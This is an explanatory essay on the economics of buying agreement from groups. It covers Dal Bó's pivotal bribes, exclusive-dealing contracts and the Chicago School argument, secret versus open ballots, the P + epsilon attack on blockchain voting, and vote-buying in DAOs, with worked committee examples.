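# How one buyer can win over a majority for almost nothing: pivotality, externalities and side deals

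## One buyer, many targets, and what agreement ought to cost

Contracting with externalities is a branch of economic theory about deals that affect people outside them. One party, the buyer, makes offers to several others, the targets, and each target's answer affects how well the others fare. The buyer pays for agreement. A lobbyist wants votes in a legislature, a bidder wants shareholders to sell, and a property developer wants the neighbours' consent. A company that sells goods is also a buyer in this sense when it pays its customers to promise not to deal with its rivals.

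When a project harms every target but the buyer needs only some of them to agree, the buyer can often get their agreement for far less than the harm the project does them, and with some kinds of offer it pays nothing at all. This weakens a common reason for giving decisions to groups. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, starts from the intuition that bribing a committee costs more than bribing one official. If that were right, courts, juries, legislatures and the boards of central banks would be harder to corrupt partly because they have many members. He also points to an old puzzle about politicians, who often sell favours for very little compared with what the favours are worth to the recipients.

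Economists have studied this problem in several settings. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart analysed takeover bids in which each small shareholder assumes that her own shares will not decide the outcome. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, studied exclusive dealing, where a monopolist pays customers not to buy from a newcomer. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, built a general model that includes takeovers, exclusive dealing and debt workouts as special cases. Dal Bó, in work on bribed committees first circulated in 2000 and published in a journal in 2007, showed that a buyer who promises money only for decisive votes can win a committee's decision and end up paying nobody. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) give the legal overview in *Divide and Conquer*. They treat that maxim as a placeholder for a family of mechanisms, which they trace through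 labour law, bankruptcy, the separation of powers, imperialism, litigation and antitrust. Economists tend to use the phrase more narrowly, for offers that treat some targets better than others.

### A committee of five

Suppose a committee of five members votes on a proposal, all at the same time. The proposal passes if at least three vote yes. If it passes, every member loses 10, including those who voted no. If it fails, nobody loses anything. In symbols, there are N = 5 targets, m = 3 of them must accept, and each target loses θ (theta) = 10 if the proposal passes. Success is worth V to the buyer. The members care only about money and whether the proposal passes, so they feel no shame in voting yes or pride in voting no. Together they lose 50 if it passes, so the proposal destroys more value than it creates whenever V is below 50.

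Two simple cases suggest what agreement ought to cost. If one member decides for a five-member committee and loses 10 by saying yes, the buyer can get her agreement for 10. (Strictly, the buyer must pay slightly more, since at exactly 10 she is indifferent, but the figures here ignore the difference.) Her four colleagues lose 40 between them, but the buyer doesn't have to compensate them. If all five must agree, each can block the proposal and so can insist on 10 for her own loss, and the buyer must pay at least 50.

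A majority rule sits between these two arrangements, but its price need not fall between 10 and 50. The buyer can get the three votes it needs for less than the price of the lone decision-maker, because of the limits on what a single vote can do.

### What a single vote can change

Before anyone has offered a member money, how her vote affects her depends entirely on how many of the other four members vote yes.

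| Other members voting yes | Her payoff if she votes no | Her payoff if she votes yes | What a yes costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Her vote decides the outcome only when exactly two others vote yes, and economists then call her pivotal. Whatever she does, the proposal fails if at most one other votes yes and passes if three or four do. Whether she is pivotal therefore depends on how her colleagues vote, not on her seniority, the strength of her opinions or the size of her loss.

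The table also shows the externality, which is the effect of one person's choice on people who had no part in making it. When a pivotal member votes yes, she loses 10 and the other members together lose 40. Even if she bargains for her full 10, the buyer pays for only a fifth of the damage her vote does. Dal Bó traces the weakness of committees to this externality. No member holds the whole right to decide, so each member's welfare depends on how the others use their share of it.

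The models use two ideas from game theory to predict what the members will do. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player best whatever the others choose. It is strictly dominant if it always does better than the alternatives, and weakly dominant if it never does worse and sometimes does better. With no money on offer, voting no is weakly dominant in the committee because it saves the member 10 in the middle row and makes no difference to her in the other two.

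The second idea, Nash equilibrium, is weaker. It is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player would gain by changing only their own. In the unpaid committee, five no votes form an equilibrium, but so do five yes votes, because a member who switched to no would still see the proposal pass four to one. Nobody would expect sensible members to all vote yes when voting no loses them nothing and might help block the proposal, but very little money is needed to make that outcome plausible.

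Suppose the buyer offers every member 1 for a yes vote, payable whether or not the proposal passes. Voting no is then no longer dominant. A yes vote leaves the member 1 better off in the top and bottom rows of the table and 9 worse off in the middle row. Five yes votes are again an equilibrium, and each member now has a positive reason to stay with it, because she collects 1 and cannot prevent the loss of 10. In a second kind of equilibrium, exactly two members take the money and the other three vote no, because each of the three knows that switching her vote would carry the proposal. All five members are better off in this equilibrium than when everyone votes yes. The definition of an equilibrium does not determine which of the two the committee will reach. Settling this problem, known as equilibrium selection, takes further assumptions about what the members expect of one another or whether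 they can talk beforehand.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston stated the pricing rule behind all this in the conclusion of a comment on the exclusive-dealing model, which they published in 2000. When the buyer makes its offers simultaneously and the targets cannot coordinate, the payment that secures a target's acceptance is a difference between two payoffs:

payment = (what the target gets by refusing) − (what the target gets by accepting, before any payment),

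with the other targets' answers held fixed in both terms. For the committee, this difference is the last column of the table.

The rule reproduces both benchmarks. The lone decision-maker gets 0 by refusing and −10 by accepting, so her price is 10. Under unanimity, if the other four accept, the fifth faces the same choice between 0 and −10. This is true of each of the five, so the total price is 50. Under majority rule, if the other four vote yes, the fifth gets −10 whether she accepts or refuses, so her price is zero. When all five accept, nobody is pivotal and the buyer owes them nothing, even if the loss θ is 1,000 instead of 10.

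Each acceptance therefore gets cheaper as more members accept. A member can ask for 10 if exactly two of her four colleagues vote yes, but for nothing if all four do. In most markets, by contrast, a buyer who wants more of something pushes its price up.

### The argument that the buyer must compensate everyone

The opposite view is stated most fully in antitrust, by the Chicago School, a group of lawyers and economists who doubted that firms could profit from many of the practices that courts had condemned. Rasmusen and colleagues trace the argument to Aaron Director and Edward Levi in 1956, then Richard Posner (not the Eric Posner of *Divide and Conquer*) in 1976 and Robert Bork in 1978. In this argument, a monopolist asks its customers to sign exclusive contracts to keep a rival out. A customer who signs gives up the lower prices that competition would have brought, and so will want at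 least that much in compensation. But monopoly pricing costs customers more than it earns the monopolist, because the higher price prevents some purchases that would have benefited both sides. The monopolist therefore cannot cover the customers' loss out of its gain. The Chicago School concluded that if firms use such contracts anyway, the contracts must serve some efficient purpose, and the law should leave them alone.

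Judges took this seriously. According to *Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013), courts routinely struck down exclusive contracts before Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* and routinely approved them afterwards, unless a plaintiff could show how the contract hurt competition.

In their numerical example, ninety retailers buy from nine producers, each of which can make any quantity at $10 a unit. Competition holds the price at $10, so each retailer buys 30 units and has a surplus of $450 (the value of the goods to the retailer, less what it pays for them). One producer now asks for exclusivity. If it wins a monopoly, it will charge $25, and each retailer will buy 15 units and have a surplus of $112.50. A retailer would therefore lose $337.50 by signing and would need at least that much in compensation. The monopolist would make $15 on each of the 15 units, or $225 per retailer.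 It would lose $112.50 on each retailer it compensated, so Bork was right on these assumptions.

Ramseyer and colleagues then change the costs. Each producer now has a fixed cost of $400 a year, and makes its first 200 units for $8 each and any further units for $10. At a price of $10, a producer has to sell 200 units to cover the fixed cost. The monopolist offers each retailer a signing bonus of $1. Suppose a retailer expects the other 89 to sign. If it refuses, it is the only customer left for a rival, which would lose $340 by selling it 30 units at $10. Even at $25 the rival would lose $145. So no rival stays in the market, and the retailer has to buy from the monopolist at $25, which leaves it with $112.50 of surplus. If it signs, it gets $113.50. It therefore signs for the extra dollar, and so do the others. The monopolist has spent $90 on bonuses, and the retailers have given up $30,375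 of surplus.

The mistake is in the second step of the Chicago argument, where the customer prices its signature. The figure of $337.50 is the loss from monopoly, and Bork was right about its size, but no single retailer is choosing between a market with competition and one without it. Once the other 89 have signed, a retailer gets $112.50 whether it signs or refuses, so it loses nothing by signing and the payment rule gives zero.

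The Chicago argument holds when the two losses are equal. Rasmusen and colleagues prove this for an industry in which a firm can be efficient at any size. A rival will then enter to serve even one free customer, so every customer can get the competitive price by refusing to sign and will not accept less than its full loss. For pricing, this resembles the committee under unanimity, because a refusal always protects the person who makes it. The compensation argument tacitly assumes that every target is in that position. Louis Kaplow identified part of the problem in 1985, in a passage that Ramseyer and colleagues quote. A customer who resists the growth of a monopoly bears the whole cost of resisting but gets only a small share of the benefit, so each prefers to leave the resistance to others.

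How much of the Chicago position survives depends partly on how common these conditions are. In *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, the critics Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed with Bork that exclusion is normally too expensive to pay for, and claimed only that it can be profitable and harmful "under certain limited conditions".

### Two routes to a low price

The $1 bonus works if each retailer expects the others to sign. If each expects the others to refuse, nobody signs, because a retailer that signed alone would be bound to pay $25 while everyone else paid $10. It would get $113.50 and its competitors $450. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the buyer isn't guaranteed its bargain. The retailers are better placed to resist than the committee, where a member who votes yes alone loses nothing and may as well take the buyer's money.

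Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, compare the situation to a stag hunt, at least where the seller must offer every customer the same terms. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner takes the hare. For the customers, refusing together is the stag and the signing bonus is the hare. Unlike in the textbook game, the seller decides how large the signing bonus is.

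So one way for a buyer to get a low price depends on the targets' expectations. Each target accepts in the belief that the others will, and their acceptances make that belief true. A buyer who relies on this has good reason to care about what the targets hear from each other. In the 2009 working-paper version of their article, Posner and colleagues list sabotaging communication channels, along with bribes and penalties, among the ways an outsider can stop a group from cooperating.

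The other route, which does not depend on gloomy expectations, is to design the offers so that accepting is a target's best answer whatever the others do. In the committee's table, refusing has an advantage only in the row with two other yes votes. An offer that removes this advantage leaves the member with no reason to vote no in any circumstances. Dal Bó's promise of money for decisive votes does this. A buyer can also offer different terms to different targets, paying a few of them enough to accept regardless, so that the rest have nothing left to protect by refusing.

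The two routes can look identical from outside, since either can end in a unanimous yes at a trivial price. They differ in what would happen if the targets became confident that their colleagues would refuse. Retailers offered a $1 bonus would then turn it down, while a committee member holding one of Dal Bó's promises would still have nothing to gain by voting no.

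## Payments promised only for decisive votes

Under Dal Bó's offer, the buyer pays a committee member only when voting yes would hurt her. In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours jointly own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and cover with houses. Each neighbour would lose θ from the sale, which needs two of the three votes. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than θ if she and exactly one other neighbour vote yes, and nothing otherwise. Dal Bó calls this a pivotal bribe because the developer owes the money only if the vote it pays for decides the outcome.

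The table shows the payoffs of one neighbour, where ε (epsilon) is the small amount by which the promised payment exceeds θ.

| Other neighbours voting yes | She votes no | She votes yes, no offer | She votes yes, with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −θ | ε |
| 2 | −θ | −θ | −θ |

Without the offer, voting no is weakly dominant, as it is in the committee of five. The offer changes only one entry, from −θ to ε. Yes is now better in the middle row and no worse in the other two, so it is weakly dominant. All three neighbours reason this way and vote yes. The sale would still have gone through if one of them had voted no, so nobody's vote was decisive, and the developer gets the land and keeps its promises without paying a bribe.

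The scheme has a weakness because voting yes is only weakly dominant. Three no votes are still an equilibrium, since a neighbour who switches alone gains nothing. Two yes votes and one no are also an equilibrium, and the developer would then owe a little over 2θ. Dal Bó rules these out by assuming that people use a weakly dominant strategy when they have one. In the 2004 version of the paper, Dal Bó removes the need for that assumption by having the developer pay an extra penny for every yes vote, decisive or not. Voting yes is then strictly better in every row, and three yes votes are the only equilibrium.

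### The price for a committee of five

In the committee of five, the buyer offers each member 0.01 for a yes vote and a further 10 if that vote is decisive.

| Other members voting yes | She votes no | She votes yes, with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −9.99 |

Each member is a penny better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five therefore vote yes, the buyer pays 0.05 in total, and the members together lose 50. If their losses were larger, the buyer would have to promise more for a decisive vote but would still pay 0.05.

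The buyer doesn't have to approach everyone. If it makes the offer to four members, they vote yes, none is decisive, and the buyer owes nothing. If it makes the offer to only three, each is decisive and the buyer owes 30 in total. Dal Bó notes that the same kind of bribery can therefore produce anything from a majority with one vote to spare to a unanimous decision, which makes it hard to recognise from the voting record.

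The argument doesn't depend on how much the buyer gains, so the committee approves the proposal even if V is below Nθ. A proposal worth 1 to the buyer would pass even if the members lost 50 in total. All five members oppose the proposal and would have rejected it if the buyer had stayed away. This differs from the harm majority voting can do without bribery, for instance when three members gain a little from something that badly hurts the other two.

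The result also undermines a common remedy for corruption, which is to give officials a good salary that they would lose by misbehaving. Suppose a president will dismiss a regulator who approves a bad project, and the job is worth θ to her. A firm then has to pay her θ, which it will not do if the project is worth less than θ to it. Dal Bó points out that the same threat against every member of a regulatory committee does not deter the firm, because no member can save her job by voting no when the others vote yes.

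A lone official's preferences also limit what a lobby asks for. A right-wing lobby has to pay a left-wing politician more for an extreme policy than for a moderate one, so it usually settles for a compromise. If a committee chooses policy through a series of votes between pairs of options, the lobby can win every vote for nothing and has no reason to moderate its demands.

Dal Bó suggests that this could help explain why political favours are so cheap. He cites American data, published by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder in 2003, in which certain interest groups received benefits worth on average about 10,000 times what they had spent. The figure is consistent with his model but does not show that anyone made such promises. Returns that large should also attract rival buyers, and Dal Bó concedes that free capture disappears when there is more than one buyer. He says it can survive if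 each potential rival has to pay even a small amount to enter the contest.

The scheme works only if there can be more yes votes than the rule requires. Under unanimity there cannot, so the price remains 50. Requiring four votes out of five would not protect the committee, because if all five members voted yes, no single vote would be decisive and the buyer would owe none of the payments promised for decisive votes.

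### Seeing the votes and being believed

The buyer can tell which votes were decisive only if it knows who voted yes and how many others did. In the abstract of the 2007 journal article, Dal Bó names the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition.

The members also have to believe that the buyer will pay. They make no commitments themselves and can vote as they please after hearing the offers. Dal Bó argues that reputation makes the buyer credible, since a large company that lobbies one legislature after another has an interest in keeping its word.

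Reputation may not make the promises credible when they exceed what the proposal is worth to the buyer. In the committee of five, a vote of three to two would oblige the buyer to pay a little over 30. If the proposal is worth only 1 to the buyer, members may doubt that they would be paid. Dal Bó therefore assumes that all offers are public and that members ignore promises that together exceed V. With three voters, capture at negligible cost is then still possible if V is greater than the combined losses of at least one pair.

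Suppose that the three losses are 4, 6 and 30, and that V is 11. The buyer offers each voter a penny for a yes vote. It also promises the first voter a further 4, and the second a further 6, if their votes are decisive. It can never owe much more than 10, which is less than V, so the voters believe it. The first two are better off voting yes however the others vote. The third knows about their offers, so she can work out that the proposal will pass. She will lose 30 however she votes, so she votes yes for the penny. With three yes votes, no single vote is decisive, and each voter gets only a penny. The buyer gains 11 and pays 0.03, while the voters' losses total 40.

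The buyer must be able to afford a majority to get this result, but it doesn't end up paying for one. The same construction works in the committee of five if V is a little over 30. The buyer promises to pay three members only if their votes are decisive, and the other two can see that the proposal will pass and vote yes for a penny.

This gives the buyer a reason to convince members that it is wealthy or has a lot at stake. They will then believe larger promises, which the buyer needs to get their votes for almost nothing. If they think it is poor, it may have to pay them much more. In an ordinary sale, by contrast, a buyer plays down how much it wants the goods so that the seller won't charge more.

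If the offers were secret, members could not add up what the buyer has promised. But then the third voter in the example would not know that the other two were voting yes, so the buyer would have to give her a sufficient reason of her own.

### When the buyer does not know the members' losses

The buyer doesn't need to know how much each member would lose. If it knows that nobody can lose more than 1,000, it can promise everyone slightly more than 1,000 for a decisive vote. This is more than most of them would require, but it costs the buyer nothing because nobody collects. As before, however, members may not believe such large promises. Dal Bó shows that capture is then no longer certain and leaves the buyer's best strategy as an open problem.

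The members may also be in the dark about one another's losses, and so about how the others will vote. Suppose that each member of a committee of three thinks that each colleague will vote yes with probability p. Her own vote is decisive if exactly one of them does, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The buyer offers her α if she is the only one to vote yes, β if her yes vote is decisive, and γ if all three vote yes. Comparing the expected payment with the expected loss, she votes yes if her loss θ is below

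β + [(1 − p)²α + p²γ] / [2p(1 − p)].

As p approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and this cutoff grows without limit. With γ = 1 and the other two payments at zero, a member will vote yes if her loss is below 4.5 when she thinks p is 0.9, or below 49.5 when she thinks p is 0.99. The payment β raises the cutoff by its full amount whatever she believes about p, and the buyer does not pay it if all three vote yes.

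By setting β high enough, the buyer can therefore ensure that all three members are certain to accept in the only symmetric equilibrium (one in which all members follow the same strategy), however small the buyer makes γ. Dal Bó proves this for cases where very large losses are sufficiently rare, as they are under any exponential distribution. He warns that there may also be asymmetric equilibria, in which the buyer sometimes fails. In an earlier model by Neeman, members vote yes for small sums because the electorate is so large that nobody expects to be decisive. In Dal Bó's model, members of a committee of three can also vote yes for small sums, because each correctly expects the other two to vote yes.

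### A personal cost of voting yes

So far the members have cared only about money and the outcome. Dal Bó also considers members who each lose η (eta) by voting yes, whether or not the proposal passes. A member may feel guilty about her vote, or her constituents may see it and refuse to re-elect her.

For three voters, the price is then the smaller of 3η and 2(η + θ). If the buyer buys all three votes, it pays each voter η for her personal cost and promises a further θ if her vote is decisive. None of the votes is decisive, so it spends only 3η. If it buys only two votes, both are decisive, and it has to pay each voter η + θ. Buying all three is cheaper if η is less than 2θ.

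Let η be 4 in the committee of five. Three yes votes would cost 3 × (4 + 10) = 42, because all three would be decisive. Four would cost 4 × 4 = 16, because none would be. A fifth would add another 4 for no benefit, so the price is 16. (Dal Bó's remark on larger committees puts the cost of this method at Nη, which is 20 here. That is right for three voters, where having a vote to spare means having all three, but in a committee of five the buyer can do without the last vote.)

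The 16 compensates four members for the personal cost of voting yes and covers none of the 50 that the committee loses from the proposal. If θ doubled to 20, the price would still be 16. Personal costs give a committee some protection because a member who votes yes bears hers in full, however the others vote. The buyer has a reason to pay for her share of the collective loss only when she could have prevented it.

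### Open votes and secret ballots

A secret ballot prevents the buyer from identifying decisive votes. The buyer can still offer money for the collective result, but must then fully compensate a bare majority, which costs 2θ with three voters and 30 with the committee of five. Secrecy therefore makes capture more expensive, but a buyer who valued the proposal at 35 could still afford to impose losses of 50.

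Vote totals are public after most elections, so a buyer could make its payments depend on them. Dal Bó finds that no such scheme lets the buyer capture the vote for free when there are three voters. For larger groups, he constructs a scheme that gives some voter a reason to switch in every definite pattern of votes that defeats the proposal, but he doubts that it would work in practice. It probably fails if voters randomise, and it requires every voter to know and work through a complicated payment schedule. To rig a general election this way, the buyer would have to advertise its bribes in the mass media.

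When voters represent other people, secrecy has a drawback, because constituents cannot see who sold a vote. In Dal Bó's model they respond to a bad decision by replacing every member, so each member who would have kept her seat loses η if the proposal passes. The price for three voters is then 2(η + θ). With open votes it is the smaller of 2(η + θ) and 3η, so opening the votes makes bribery cheaper when η is less than 2θ and otherwise leaves the price unchanged. When the price is unchanged, open votes have the advantage that constituents can remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

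Dal Bó therefore recommends secret voting unless those who vote are strongly accountable to well-informed constituents. He would keep the ballot secret in general elections, where voters answer only to themselves, and record votes in legislatures. He finds a similar pattern among central banks. When he wrote, the European Central Bank and the Bundesbank, whose board members represent countries or regions, voted in secret, while the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve made their votes public. Five central banks are too few to test the explanation. His advice also assumes that the ballot is secret from the buyer. If a spy reports the votes to the buyer, secrecy hides them only from the constituents.

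### Rewards owed only if the attack fails

Blockchains can give a buyer both visible votes and credible promises. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Votes recorded on it are often public. A smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, can hold the buyer's money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a scheme very close to Dal Bó's in this setting in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. He was discussing SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on whether a statement is true and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward P. If each voter expects the others to be honest, each expects to earn P by voting honestly too.

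Suppose the true answer is 0 and a buyer wants the system to record 1. The buyer promises P + ε to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| Majority votes | She votes 0 | She votes 1, no promise | She votes 1, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 0 | P + ε |
| 1 | 0 | P | P |

Voting 1 is now better in both rows, so everyone votes 1. The system records the false answer and pays the voters their usual P, and the buyer owes nothing.

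Dal Bó's voters care about what the committee decides, and his buyer promises to pay for decisive votes. SchellingCoin's voters instead want to be on the winning side, and Buterin's buyer promises to pay if the attack fails. In both schemes, the buyer insures voters against the one situation in which helping it would hurt them, and that situation doesn't arise if they all help. The buyer doesn't have to convince anyone that it will win because, as Buterin points out, even voters who are certain that the attack will fail do best by supporting it.

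Buterin applied the same argument to Bitcoin, where the computers that extend the ledger earn a reward only if the branch they work on becomes the accepted one. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and he thought the participants might be altruistic enough to make an attacker unsure of success. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach*, a 2024 survey, classifies the P + epsilon attack as theoretical.

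Buterin discussed several defences. One, which he attributed to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down large deposits and to take more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. The buyer must then promise each voter more than the deposit. A successful attack would still cost the buyer nothing, but the buyer could attempt one only if it convinced voters that it had that much money. The defence relies on the credibility limit that Dal Bó analysed.

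Another proposal lets each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so that a buyer would have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin thought this fragile. If voters expect a buyer to pay in full for one round far in the future, they have a reason to vote the buyer's way in every earlier round.

Voters might also agree to split 51 to 49 in favour of the truth, so that the attack narrowly fails and the buyer has to pay the 49%. But everyone in the 51% would do better by switching sides, and if they do, the attack succeeds.

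A follow-up post the next month, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), turned to a defence that relies on people outside the vote. When voters disagree, the ledger splits into two versions, each with its own currency, and users choose between them. The voters whom the buyer has won over may then be rewarded in a currency nobody wants. The drawback is that the ledger's own rules no longer settle the dispute.

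### Bribes enforced by software

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares different conditions for payment in a model of ledgers where a participant's influence depends on how many of the ledger's tokens it owns. A successful attack that people notice lowers the token's price, which hurts every holder, including those who refused the bribe.

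If the buyer pays for obedience whether or not the attack succeeds, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to behave honestly. In some equilibria, some participants take the money and the attack fails. In another, all of them take it and the attack succeeds. The committee of five has the same two kinds of equilibrium when the buyer offers every member a flat payment of 1. If the buyer pays only when the attack succeeds, universal honesty is an equilibrium again, because a participant who accepts the bribe alone collects nothing, but universal acceptance is an equilibrium too. A buyer that pays only for success therefore saves money if the attack fails, but gives up the guarantee that Dal Bó's and Buterin's schemes provide.

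Karakostas and colleagues also studied two penalties for provable misbehavior. Slashing takes a participant's deposit, and dilution withholds newly issued tokens. Like η in the committee, either penalty is a cost to the individual who goes along with the attack, and under suitable conditions it makes honesty an equilibrium. But these penalties are in the ledger's own tokens. If everyone else has taken the bribe and the attack is about to wreck the token's price, an honest participant has little to gain by protecting her deposit, so the more the attack damages the price, the less the buyer has to spend to keep everyone bribed.

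The secret ballot is harder to rely on in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually vote on proposals in proportion to the tokens they hold. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) argue in *DAO Decentralization* that a buyer who needs a given number of tokens will find it cheaper to bribe many small holders than a few large ones, because small holders are less likely to be pivotal. Spreading votes more widely, as DAOs usually aim to do, can therefore make them cheaper to capture, though the buyer has to reach more people. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, adds that delegates who vote with other people's tokens may be cheap to bribe because they don't own the tokens that would lose value, so they resemble committee members with a small θ.

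In an ordinary election, someone who sells her vote can take the money and still vote as she likes, because the buyer cannot check. Austgen and colleagues built a prototype to show that software can pay DAO members only if they vote as instructed, while hiding who took part. In 2023 they considered this a realistic future threat but not a current one, because a few large holders still dominated most DAOs. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) reports the design and testing of bribery contracts that target the process Ethereum's computers use to reach agreement.

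Cryptographers call a voting system coercion-resistant if voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists finding practical ways to achieve this when software enforces vote-buying as an unsolved problem. Austgen and colleagues suggest a partial defence, which is to require each voter to prove that she knows the whole secret key controlling her vote. This would show that she has not handed the key to a program that restricts its use, so she could still take a buyer's money and vote no.

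## Flat payments to more members than the vote requires

Dal Bó notes that a buyer may have no quick and safe way to communicate a promise that depends on how everyone votes, and that such a promise can start arguments a simpler offer would avoid. The simplest alternative is a flat offer, in which the buyer pays a member a fixed sum for voting yes, however her colleagues vote.

To be sure of winning the committee of five with flat offers, the buyer has to spend 30. Suppose it offers 10 to two members and less than 10 to the other three. The two may accept while the three refuse, and the proposal then fails by one vote. None of the three would switch, because her vote would pass the proposal and she would lose 10 in return for a smaller payment. To rule this out, the buyer has to offer 10 to a third member. Dal Bó's general price for a sure win is (N + 1)/2 times θ, which fully compensates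 a bare majority and pays the others nothing. The buyer must pay for yes votes even if the proposal fails, so it needs to have the money in advance.

A penny each is enough if the members expect one another to accept. But as with a flat payment of 1, there is also an equilibrium in which only two accept and the proposal fails. Winning over the same committee can cost 0.05 or 30, depending on whether the buyer is willing to rely on the members' expectations.

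When payments depend only on the outcome, Dal Bó puts the price of guaranteed passage slightly above 30, because a member who gets exactly 10 when the proposal passes is no better off than if it had failed. Token payments of this kind may not secure passage, because a member who expects four yes votes will collect her penny however she votes, so it gives her no reason to vote yes.

### When members do not know one another's losses

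Members of a real committee may not know how much their colleagues dislike a proposal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, show that this uncertainty can make flat offers much cheaper. In their main example, two of three members must vote yes, and each member privately knows her own loss, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer announces its offers publicly and wants to be certain that the proposal passes.

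If the buyer makes an offer to only two members, it needs both votes. Each is then decisive whenever the other votes yes, so the buyer has to pay each member 1, the largest possible loss, or 2 in total.

Suppose the buyer offers the same payment b to all three members. Each votes yes if her loss is below a cutoff v, which is also the probability that a colleague votes yes. As in Dal Bó's committee of three, her vote is decisive with probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes.

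| Cutoff v | Chance that a vote is decisive | Expected cost of a yes vote at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.256 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A cutoff v below 1 can be an equilibrium only if the expected cost at that cutoff equals the payment. This cost is 2v²(1 − v), which reaches its maximum of 8/27, or about 0.296, at v = 2/3. If the buyer offers slightly more than that, no such cutoff exists and all three members vote yes. The buyer pays just over 8/9 in total, which is less than half the price of two votes and well below the members' average combined loss of 1.5.

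A slightly smaller payment makes the proposal much less certain to pass. At 0.25, members may settle on a cutoff of 0.5, and the proposal then passes only half the time. Louis-Sidois and Musolff always assume that members play the equilibrium in which the proposal is least likely to pass, so the price of 8/9 does not depend on members being pessimistic.

It relies instead on a chain of reasoning. Suppose each member is offered 0.30. A member who would lose less than 0.30 votes yes even if she is sure that her vote is decisive. Her colleagues know this, so each puts her own chance of being decisive at no more than 0.70. Members with losses up to about 0.43 therefore accept too. The maximum chance of being decisive then falls to 0.57, so members with losses up to 0.525 also accept. After further rounds of this reasoning, everyone accepts.

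If every member is known to lose exactly 0.5, the chain cannot start, because nobody's loss is small enough for them to accept a low offer whatever the others do. One member may accept 0.25 while the other two refuse. To be sure of winning, the buyer must then pay two members 0.5 each, which is Dal Bó's price.

The same calculation works for the committee of five if each loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, so that the average is still 10.

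| Members who get an offer | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 20.7 |

The buyer saves money by paying for two more votes than it needs, and it spends less than the 30 it would have to pay if every loss were known to be 10.

### How many votes to buy

In their main theorem, Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the cheapest number of equal payments is at least 3m/2 − 1, where m is the number of votes required, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. In large committees, the buyer therefore offers payments to at least about 50% more members than the vote requires. The number rises as members' losses become more varied, and when losses are spread evenly from zero upwards, the buyer pays everyone. In other models, such as Groseclose and Snyder's, the buyer seeks surplus votes because of the threat of a rival buyer.

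The figure of 50% comes from weighing the extra payments against each member's smaller chance of being decisive. If k members get offers and their losses are almost equal, they resist best when each votes yes with probability about m/k, which puts the expected number of yes votes close to the threshold. In a large committee, the chance that a vote is decisive is then roughly proportional to 1/√[k(m/k)(1 − m/k)]. Each payment is proportional to that chance and the buyer makes k of them, so the total is smallest when k³/(k − m) is smallest, which is at k = 3m/2.

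The theorem assumes that all members who get an offer follow the same strategy. When losses are almost equal, members can do better if some accept and others refuse, as in the example with known losses, so the saving is least secure in the case that produces the 50% figure. It is more secure when losses vary widely, because Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the proposal then passes even if members follow different strategies.

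Unequal payments are sometimes cheaper. Suppose each of three members is equally likely to lose 1 or nothing if the proposal passes. Equal payments that guarantee a win cost 1.5, but the buyer can win for 1.03 by offering 0.51 to two members and 0.01 to the third. Anyone who loses nothing accepts, so no vote can be decisive with probability above one half. The two members offered 0.51 therefore accept whatever their losses. The third member knows the proposal will pass without her vote, so she accepts 0.01.

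Enlarging a committee raises the price, but less than proportionally. If the committee of three becomes a committee of six that needs four votes, the price rises from 0.89 to 1.32. Requiring a larger majority gives more protection. With losses between 0 and 20, the committee of five costs 20.7 when three votes are enough and 32.8 when four are needed. Under unanimity it costs 100, five times the largest possible loss.

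Having members vote one after another raises the buyer's cost in a small committee and lowers it in a large one. The buyer still announces all its offers beforehand, but members see the earlier votes. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, it must pay each of the N members 1/(N − m + 1). That raises the price of the committee of five from 20.7 to 33.3. In a committee of 101 that needs 51 votes, the buyer spends just under 2 in total, compared with about 4 if everyone votes at once, even though the members' combined loss averages about 50. The total is lower in a large committee because it has many early voters, who take the money and leave it to later ones to stop the proposal.

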